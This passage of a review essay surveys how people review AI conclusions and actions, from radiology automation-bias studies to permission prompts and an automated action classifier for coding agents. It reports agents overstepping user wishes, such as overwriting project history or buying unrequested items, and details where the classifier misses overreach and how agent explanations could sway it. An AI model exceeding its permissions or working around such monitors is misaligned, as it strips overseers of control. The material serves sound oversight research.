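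A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests another drawback of answering first. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose exercises for others with various kinds of AI help. In one version, participants answered first, and the AI then explained how its choice differed from theirs. In another, the AI predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how its own choice differed from that, without asking participants to answer first. Accuracy and learning were similar in both versions, but people who had to answer first felt less competent and less in control. A good guess at the reviewer's likely mistake may therefore be as useful for decision quality as a recorded first answer.

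*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies in which showing people the system's answer first made them faster and more confident, but also more likely to anchor on that answer. An organisation with many routine alerts might reasonably accept the anchoring risk, and ask reviewers for their own answer first only when a mistake would be serious or they have time.

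In sign-off, a first answer also records what the reviewer thought before reading the diagnosis, a benefit these experiments did not measure. If an engineer first writes "database" and then approves "the 14:02 release", the organisation can later check which was right, and whether the tool tends to change people's minds for better or worse.

### Evidence for and against each explanation

Most decision aids recommend an answer and give reasons for it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a more radical design in which the system recommends nothing and instead shows the evidence for and against each explanation the person is considering. In the checkout case, the engineer might see one column of evidence about the release, another about a database fault and a third about the payment provider.

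Le and colleagues implemented this idea with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x, it is

log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)].

Evidence with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, evidence with a negative weight counts against it, and evidence with a weight near zero hardly distinguishes it from the alternatives.

An example with invented numbers shows why, by this measure, the 13:58 alert matters much more than the failures that followed the release. Suppose failures after 14:02 are 99% likely if the release was to blame and 90% likely if something else was. Using natural logarithms, their weight is only 0.1. Suppose also that an alert at 13:58 is 2% likely if the release was to blame, allowing for a wrong clock or an unrelated fault, and 60% likely otherwise. Its weight is −3.4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent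 under each hypothesis, an engineer who initially gave the release a 50% chance of being the cause should now give it about 4%.

Tests of Miller's proposal have produced conflicting results. Le and colleagues asked online participants to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it, some saw that evidence without the prediction, and some saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction. The third group made the most accurate judgements. Their answers matched the AI's wrong predictions less often than the first group's did, but also matched its correct predictions slightly less often. This trade-off resembles that of forcing designs, except that here overall accuracy improved.

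*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In this preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The table gives the average error for each kind of help, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% scores 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Average error | Average time |
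|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 s |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 s |

The differences in error could all be due to chance, but every group with access to the evidence was significantly slower than the groups without it. In the group that had to click for evidence, which came closest to Miller's proposal, 63% of participants opened it in every round, and the rest decided without it at least once.

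Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues gave people six facts about each house and showed some of the evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz gave people 20 facts about each person and, in the last group, hid the evidence behind buttons. The AI in the income task was also little better than the participants, so it could help them less. Neither task resembled a diagnosis, in which one fact, such as the time of an alert, can settle the question. Showing evidence for and against may be more useful when it includes such a fact, but neither experiment tested this.

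Fischer and colleagues describe a study by Cabitza and others in which showing doctors evidence on both sides did little for their diagnostic accuracy but made them more confident in their final decisions.

The format also takes effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends it for high-stakes decisions by experts who have time to explore the options, and acknowledges that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller allows that recommendations may still be better for decisions made in large numbers. An engineer woken at night by a failing checkout has a high-stakes decision to make but very little time, so a single line with the strongest evidence against the diagnosis may be more practical than three full columns, though none of these experiments tested this.

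## Reader studies in medicine

Radiologists have worked with computer-generated findings for more than twenty years, and medicine has a standard experiment, the reader study, for measuring how well they judge those findings. Clinicians (the readers) interpret a set of cases whose correct answers the researchers already know, for instance from a biopsy. They usually interpret each case twice, with and without AI results, several weeks apart so that they have time to forget the images. To find out what happens when the software is wrong, researchers either choose cases it got wrong or plant false results.

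The participants in reader studies are experts doing a version of their own job, so these studies are closer to workplace sign-off than most experiments with online volunteers. Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the share of diseased patients that readers flag, which is a different measure from d′, and "specificity" for the share of healthy patients that readers clear. A reader can catch an AI error either by flagging a patient whose cancer the AI missed or by clearing a healthy patient the AI flagged.

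### Triage, marks and diagnoses in US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates radiology software according to what the software gives the clinician. The current federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, have separate rules for software that prioritises images, software that marks suspicious areas, software that assesses a finding, and software that both finds and assesses.

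| Type of software | What it may provide | Limits | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | An alert that an urgent image is waiting | No marks on the image, and no case leaves the reading queue | Effective triage, such as a shorter wait for review |
| Detection | Marks on areas that may be abnormal | No triage and no recommended diagnosis | Clinicians perform better with it |
| Diagnosis | An assessment of how suspicious a lesion is for cancer | The clinician makes the diagnosis and decides on care | Clinicians perform better with it |
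| Detection and diagnosis | The location and nature of a fracture, lesion or other finding | No replacement for the clinician's full review | Clinicians like the intended users perform better with it |

Triage software has the tightest limits on what it may show. The FDA's *Product Classification* database describes it as giving no information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". The software's maker must show that urgent images get attention sooner, but not that radiologists interpret them better.

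The rule about the reading queue limits the damage from a wrong triage result, because a radiologist still sees an image that the software failed to flag, only later. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examines a workflow without this safeguard, in which ophthalmologists review only the images that the AI flags, so nobody can catch a case it misses. The share of diseased eyes detected fell significantly for two of the three diseases tested.

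If the FDA's scheme applied to database outages, the maker of a tool that identifies the cause of an outage and sets how urgently the database team should look would be making two kinds of claim, and would need evidence for each. But the rules govern what the software shows, not what the clinician has to answer, so a radiologist can be asked a triage question with the software's verdict beside it.

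In 2025 the AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt all four types of software from review before sale, under certain conditions. The agency refused in April 2026, for reasons Carey describes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. One reason was that the methods for evaluating detection software don't suit software that scores a finding for diagnosis. The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice changes in a product's safety or effectiveness by examining the images or through routine testing. The correct answer often isn't available until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis, and a doctor looking at a screening mammogram may need a biopsy to learn whether the software was right. Similarly, an engineer who reads only a causal conclusion may need other evidence to learn whether it is right.

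### A triage question beside a wrong verdict

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists whether a patient needed a follow-up CT scan, a yes-or-no question much like Prompt B. A CT scan shows more detail than an X-ray, so the radiologists were deciding whether to investigate further and didn't have to name a disease. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

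Each radiologist read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer, confirmed by biopsy. The first session had no AI results. In the other three, a supposed AI result, "Normal" or "Abnormal", appeared in the corner of the image and the experimenter read it aloud. The researchers had chosen these results themselves without using an AI system. They made 78 correct and 12 wrong, with four cancers labelled "Normal" and eight healthy patients labelled "Abnormal". They told the radiologists that they were evaluating several AI programs.

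In one session with AI, the radiologists believed the AI's results would be kept. In another, they believed the results would be deleted. In the last, they again believed the results would be kept, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal". The table covers only the 12 patients whose AI results were wrong, and includes the radiologists' answers for the same patients without AI for comparison.

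| Session | Cancers with no follow-up (AI result "Normal") | Healthy patients sent for follow-up (AI result "Abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Without AI, the radiologists almost never missed these four cancers, but they missed a third of them when they saw a wrong "Normal" result that would stay on file. The wrong results led them to request too few scans for patients with cancer and too many for healthy patients, so the AI had not simply made them more or less cautious. In the session where results were kept without a box, they requested a scan for 67% of these cancer patients and 86% of these healthy patients, which is worse than choosing at random.

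A narrow triage question therefore did not prevent automation bias. It may still have reduced it, but Bernstein and colleagues could not test this because they did not ask another group for a diagnosis. The word "Abnormal" on their screen also comes close to answering whether the patient needs another scan, whereas Prompt B shows no verdict. Their result therefore applies mainly to interfaces that narrow the question but leave the verdict in view.

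The figures rest on only 20 judgements per session, from five radiologists who each saw four falsely reassuring results. Bernstein and colleagues excluded a sixth radiologist who suspected the study's real purpose. The 33% estimate has a 95% interval from 21.5% to 46.9%. The harm from wrong results was still clear, although one of the six comparisons with the unaided session narrowly missed statistical significance.

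A larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a similar effect when 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, which help doctors decide what to do next but are not diagnoses (Medical Xpress, 2023). The supposed AI suggested the wrong category for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These comparisons exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures.

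### Disagreement on the record

Bernstein and colleagues expected radiologists to follow wrong AI results more often if the results stayed in the patient's record. They suggest that agreeing with a recorded result feels safer, because overruling it creates evidence that a lawyer could use if the AI turns out to have been right.

The radiologists followed the AI more when they thought its results would be kept, but only by about six percentage points for both kinds of error. The difference was statistically significant for unnecessary scans (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). The effect might be larger in a hospital, because the experiment could not reproduce the fear of a lawsuit. It might also be weaker than it looks, because the analysis includes five people.

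Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. Accountability could plausibly also increase it, depending on what the record exposes. People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to check the evidence, but if they expect trouble only for contradicting the machine, they have a reason to agree with it.

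Many sign-off systems create the second incentive by accident. An engineer who rejects an automated diagnosis leaves a visible disagreement in the incident file and may have to defend it if the diagnosis proves right. An engineer who approves a wrong diagnosis can point to the tool. Deleting the tool's conclusion would remove this asymmetry, but the organisation needs that conclusion to calculate a catch rate later. Requiring reasons for approvals as well as rejections, as in the student writing experiment, would keep the record and make reviewers defend agreement too, though that experiment did not test the effect on fear of blame.

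### Boxes, confidence scores and what people prefer

The box in the final session seemed to help. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% when the result was kept without a box to 20.7% when boxes were added (p = 0.04). Unnecessary scans also fell, but that could have been chance (p = 0.19). Oddly, the clear improvement came on images that had no box, because the software drew one only when its result was "Abnormal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the other images, leaving them more attention for those without.

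Practice could also explain the result. The session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 images for the fourth time. The sessions were months apart, but no comparison group read the images four times without boxes.

Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, compared ways of displaying a commercial product's output. Ten radiologists looked for lumps in the lung on 140 chest X-rays, 81 of which showed one. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased patient as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Like d′, AUC measures discernment separately from caution.

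| Display | AUC | Difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text only | 0.87 | p < .001 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | p = .46 |
| Text, confidence score and image overlay | 0.80 | p = .66 |

Text alone raised d′ from about 1.3 to 1.6 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. Text with a score, or with a score and an overlay showing where the finding was, produced no detectable benefit over no AI. Yet eight of the ten radiologists preferred the display with all three. Tang and colleagues recommend testing an interface on performance as well as preference.

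The results from Tang and colleagues don't show that extra detail does harm. They compared each display with no AI, and a significant result for only one display doesn't establish that the displays differ from each other. The radiologists also had only 25 seconds per image, perhaps too little to use both a score and an overlay. An engineer with ten minutes might benefit from detail that would distract a hurried one. The mismatch between the displays' results and users' preferences is more useful to product teams, who often choose approval prompts by asking users which one they like.

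### Cancers that the software did not mark

*Automation bias in action*, a published abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), describes what happened when detection software missed a cancer. Ten people who read mammograms for the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 cases that it marked wrongly.

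For cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Readers apparently took the absence of a correct mark as reassurance, although the tool had not reported that these women were healthy. An engineer could likewise take a diagnosis that doesn't mention the database as a sign that the database is fine, even if the tool never examined it.

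The eye-tracking results give some support to the idea that readers searched less with AI. They made 0.44 fixations (brief pauses of the gaze) per second on the missed cancers with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses, in a passage from the full paper that Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain the loss of almost half of the detections. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

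Surprisingly, readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of the wrongly marked cases with AI, compared with 21% without it. They therefore made fewer unnecessary recalls with AI, whereas in Bernstein's experiment a wrong "Abnormal" led to many more unnecessary scans.

The scores beside the marks may explain the difference. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram with three wrong marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it. Readers could have taken a score of 35 as a sign that an area was probably harmless, whereas Bernstein's "Abnormal" label included no such sign. If so, showing a graded score instead of a flat verdict gives reviewers a reason to dismiss weak findings.

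With AI, readers recalled fewer of the patients whose cancers the tool had missed and fewer of the healthy patients it had marked. Part of the fall from 71% to 39% may therefore reflect a greater reluctance to recall patients in general. Applying the signal detection formulas to the medians gives a rise of about 0.7 in the criterion for recalling a patient and a fall of about 0.3 in d′. This calculation is rough, and the cases were deliberately difficult. Every reader also did the AI session second, so some of the change could come from rereading the images.

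Reading time may limit how many marks are practical. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no visible marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The researchers want makers to reduce missed cancers without increasing the number of marks. This may be difficult because lowering the threshold for a mark normally produces more of them.

### A first opinion and a heatmap

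AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Pesapane and colleagues tested the answer-first approach on six breast radiologists in Milan. The radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI advice, then with AI advice plus a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the software. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, a change small enough to be plausible.

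When the AI's wrong advice appeared first, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own reading first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The two figures measure slightly different things, because someone in the AI-first group might have made the same mistake unaided. Still, recording an opinion first gave little obvious protection. Pesapane and colleagues nevertheless include an initial unaided reading in their proposals for a safer workflow.

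With heatmaps, the shares fell by about half, to 17.8% and 17.2%. The researchers' adjusted estimates show a smaller effect. Heatmaps multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by 0.56 when it came first and by 0.61 when it came second, whereas the raw counts give about 0.4 for both. The heatmap readings came after the readings with plain advice, so practice may explain some of the drop, as with Bernstein's boxes.

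A heatmap could help by giving the radiologist something to check. If the software recommends further tests but the highlighted tissue looks normal, the radiologist can see the mismatch. Tang and colleagues found no such benefit from their overlay, but they measured performance across all their cases and allowed 25 seconds for each. Pesapane and colleagues instead measured how people responded to wrong advice. An overlay might expose particular errors without improving average performance. When a tool draws a causal conclusion, the nearest equivalent to a heatmap is the log lines it cites.

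The experiment varied the timing of the advice and the presence of a heatmap, but not how confident the advice appeared. It therefore did not test Pesapane's comment to AuntMinnieEurope that "a confident algorithm can also make an error more persuasive", though that may well be true. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice more often than the most experienced, in 41.7% of AI-first readings without heatmaps compared with 30.0%, but each of these groups had only two people.

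### Frequent errors in tests, rare errors at work

The AI error rates in these experiments are artificial. The AI was wrong in 13% of Bernstein's cases, 30% of Pesapane's and 47% of Taib's. At least half of the patients in each study had cancer, whereas the Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), supposes that about 0.4% of people in a North American screening population do. Wolfe notes that readers miss a larger share of cases as a disease becomes rarer.

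A reviewer who rarely meets a wrong diagnosis may catch a smaller share of them than these studies imply. Bernstein and colleagues also expect wrong results to mislead radiologists more in practice, partly because they planted them on images that radiologists were likely to read correctly unaided. But a hospital radiologist has the patient's history, other views of the image and colleagues to consult, and knows that a mistake could hurt someone. The experiments are stronger evidence that wrong results can mislead experts than of how often this happens in practice.

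These studies do not show that radiologists should work without AI, because a tool can improve average results even if it makes its own errors harder to catch. In Bernstein's experiment, radiologists were more accurate with AI than without it on the 78 patients for whom the AI's result was correct. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a study in which AI support improved breast cancer detection. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) summarises another in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate to a level similar to that of breast specialists.

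People don't always defer more to software than to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with an AI first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI wrongly flagged more healthy patients and the second readers' corrections did not make up the difference. The second readers' greater success in correcting the AI contrasts with the Greek grading experiment, in which teachers corrected harsh grades less fully when they believed an AI had produced them.

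### When the AI explains its diagnosis

Most of this evidence concerns marks and labels on images, whereas an automated outage report is closer to an argument, with a sequence of events, a proposed mechanism and a conclusion. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested written explanations of that kind on 101 US radiologists in 2026. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short history and at least one scan, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing it from a list.

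In one study, researchers randomly assigned radiologists to work without AI or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
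|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column show results separately for wrong diagnoses with sound explanations and those with faulty ones. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors, but the last column doesn't support this for step-by-step reasoning versus a single diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often in both formats. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 gave more correct diagnoses, and radiologists followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often.

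The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they looked only at patients for whom GPT-4 was either right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for decision time and text length reduced the gain from step-by-step reasoning over no AI from 12.2 points to 4.6. An organisation that asks its tool for longer explanations may therefore not raise its reviewers' catch rate.

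The result for ranked diagnoses is more worrying. Radiologists who saw five possibilities accepted most of GPT-4's wrong first choices, even though a list of alternatives seems like a sensible way to avoid fixing on one cause. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so people stop thinking of others. The comparison between formats is not quite fair, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, and its first choice was wrong for only seven of the 20 patients.

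An example in the paper suggests a further explanation. The patient had a cancer that began in the eye, a diagnosis missing from GPT-4's list. GPT-4 called its first choice the best fit and gave reasons why each of the other four was less likely, so the alternatives served as an argument for the first choice. An outage report could have the same effect if it listed "database fault" and dismissed it in a sentence. An unranked list might encourage a wider search, but Spitzer and colleagues did not test one. They also did not ask whether a patient needed a subspecialist, so their experiment can't show whether radiologists who were misled about the diagnosis would still have referred the patient to the right specialist.

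## Approval prompts in daily use

In most experiments on approval prompts, each person judges only a dozen or so cases, but someone working with an AI agent may answer hundreds of requests a day. The best data on how people respond to such frequent requests come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Developers using these agents approve actions rather than conclusions about a cause, but the data still show how people respond to repeated prompts.

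### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It can also present a plan for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

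Neither percentage is a catch rate. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. The vendor recorded whether each tester approved the prompt.

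The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic does not give the testers' false alarm rate, which is needed to calculate their sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). As a rough guide, if they refused harmless commands as often as ordinary users refuse permission prompts (3% of the time), their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. They would have some ability to recognise danger but would hardly ever refuse anything. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would catch about 65% of dangerous commands but also refuse 35% of harmless ones. A warning that only made people more suspicious would therefore seriously disrupt work.

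Testers' catch rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. Anthropic attributes such declines to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But testers who have just seen 50 harmless commands also have some reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and in Lijo's model that expectation alone would make them check less. A break should help with fatigue, while occasional planted errors should help more if people have learned to expect no danger. Testers who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so those tested at that point may have been less careful from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so earlier prompts that day can't explain most of the misses.

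The setting could also have lowered the catch rate. The testers weren't working on their own projects and none of their own files were at risk, so they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous. With more than a thousand people, sampling error is a minor concern (the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 16%), but the rate for developers protecting their own work could be quite different.

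The same article announced that auto mode would become the default, so Anthropic was also justifying a product change. It supports the change with usage data from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work. The company also doesn't say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

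Reviewers might be even worse at reviewing diagnoses than commands. The on-call engineers who tried the diagnostic assistant ARGUS questioned its proposed fixes but not its account of the cause.

### Why people reject more plans

The structure of a plan may explain the extra rejections. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a command may be a line of code whose effects the user has to work out. A command that runs a script, for example, can look routine whatever the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. In its analysis of 290 incident reports, user review contributed to 105 incidents. Of these, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, typically by showing a command without its effect on files.

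But plans and commands differ in other ways. Users probably see far fewer plans, so they have more time for each. A bad plan can also waste an hour of the agent's work, while a typical command changes little. And plans may contain more that users want to change.

The gap in rejection rates between commands and plans could come entirely from how often each is unsuitable. A reviewer who rejects 80% of unsuitable requests and 2% of suitable ones, whatever the type, would reject about 3% of commands if 1% of them are unsuitable, and about 39% of plans if 47% of them are. The tester study suggests that people catch far fewer than 80% of unsuitable commands, but there is no matching study of plans, so nobody knows whether people judge plans better.

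Developers may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they found an error. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), chosen a poor or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. Plans reveal the first two problems early, and the developer is the best judge of both. Spotting a dangerous command depends more on technical knowledge and attention.

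Careful developers also contribute to the high approval rate for commands. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), perhaps because heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more requests. However, the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

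A permission prompt is also narrower than a plan, since it covers one action rather than a goal, a method and many steps. If narrowness alone made people careful, they would scrutinise commands more than plans. Answering a narrow triage question such as "Does this need the database team?" could become just as automatic as approving commands if an engineer had to do it a hundred times a day. To isolate the effect of structure, an experiment could put the same mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, in a plan for some people and in a command for others. Both groups would need to see the same number of requests and the same number of faults.

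### Handing routine checks to software

Anthropic's remedy is to stop asking users to approve most actions. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews potentially harmful actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

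Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how the classifier works in two passes. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, the second pass cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

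The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to sway the classifier toward approval. Adding the explanations and tool results back made the classifier worse at detecting overreach. Withholding the explanations is similar to hiding the conclusion from a human reviewer, but the classifier's performance is only weak evidence of how people would respond.

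In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user might say "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) without intending to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, and the classifier can't look that up, so a short question about intent, such as "Should this also delete the copies on the shared server?", could be more useful here than a request to approve a line of code.

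In March, Anthropic wrote that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode was "arguably a regression". In August, it compared auto mode with what users typically do and concluded that auto mode was safer. Both can be true, since few people review every command carefully. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on).

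In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that software does better than a person who must constantly click "OK". But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He prefers to deny agents access to data and tools that could cause serious harm, which limits the damage if a person or a classifier wrongly approves an action.

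Anthropic's approach would be harder to apply to causal conclusions, because a wrong diagnosis can look exactly like a right one. The danger is easier to see in a command to delete a database.

### Supporting the reviewer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and argue that companies should support human reviewers as seriously as they improve their agents. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

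They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train agents on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agents will then produce more of these summaries, making careless approval even easier. The loop is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

The paper proposes changes to both the approval prompt and the reviewer's job. A reviewer might record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before approving a high-stakes action. The prompt could group related actions so that the reviewer judges a finished piece of work. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have reviewers regularly do the task without AI, and avoid giving the job to someone who benefits from approvals. Deliberately planted errors could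 show when a reviewer needs a break or retraining.

Mitchell and colleagues don't test these measures, and the evidence for them varies. Students who had to write a reason for each decision were better at judging AI suggestions, but they had only eight to judge. People who had to write a reason for each of a hundred commands would probably start repeating a stock phrase. Time is also a problem, because volunteers took a median of 33 seconds with the organised approval display that Hossain and colleagues tested. At that pace, a hundred requests would take 55 minutes.

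Review times and missed seeded errors can reveal falling attention, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking them is workplace surveillance and that a manager could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know someone is timing them may also just leave a prompt open longer.

Mitchell and colleagues, like Anthropic, recommend automated checks for properties that need no human judgement, and limits on which actions require approval. They disagree mainly about whether such tools are enough. Mitchell and colleagues say they aren't, because a reviewer who has lost the relevant skills can't use better information well. Someone who rarely sees a command may be more alert when one arrives, but may also have forgotten how to read it.

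### Checking at chosen points

Reviewers could also check at a few well-chosen moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) modelled when to place those checks in a long task. They first watched eight people supervise AI agents. When a final result looked wrong, people typically went back to the beginning, searched for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

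The model calculates the expected time for this routine by adding, for each possible position of the next check, the time to confirm the work so far and the expected time to find, correct and redo any faulty steps. It then places the checks to minimize the total. One task in the later experiment had 12 steps, each with a 91% chance of being right. The chance that all 12 would be right was 32%, compared with 69% for the first four. A check after step four would therefore find an error in almost a third of cases, with at most four steps to search and redo.

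In the experiment, 48 people each supervised simulated agents on shopping, image-editing and video-game tasks. They did each kind of task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, made little difference when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late.

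Zhou and colleagues compared checkpoints with one final check, not with approval of every step, so the result doesn't show how much time a user would save by answering fewer prompts. They also measured time, not the share of errors caught. They assume in their model that a person who checks will notice any error, although participants failed to identify the error in five of the 40 trials with the first eight people. A model for sign-off would need to include a chance of missing an error that grows with the number of checks. With that change, the best design would probably have fewer checks, placed where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

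### Rules written in advance

If people approve too readily in the moment, deciding beforehand might help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

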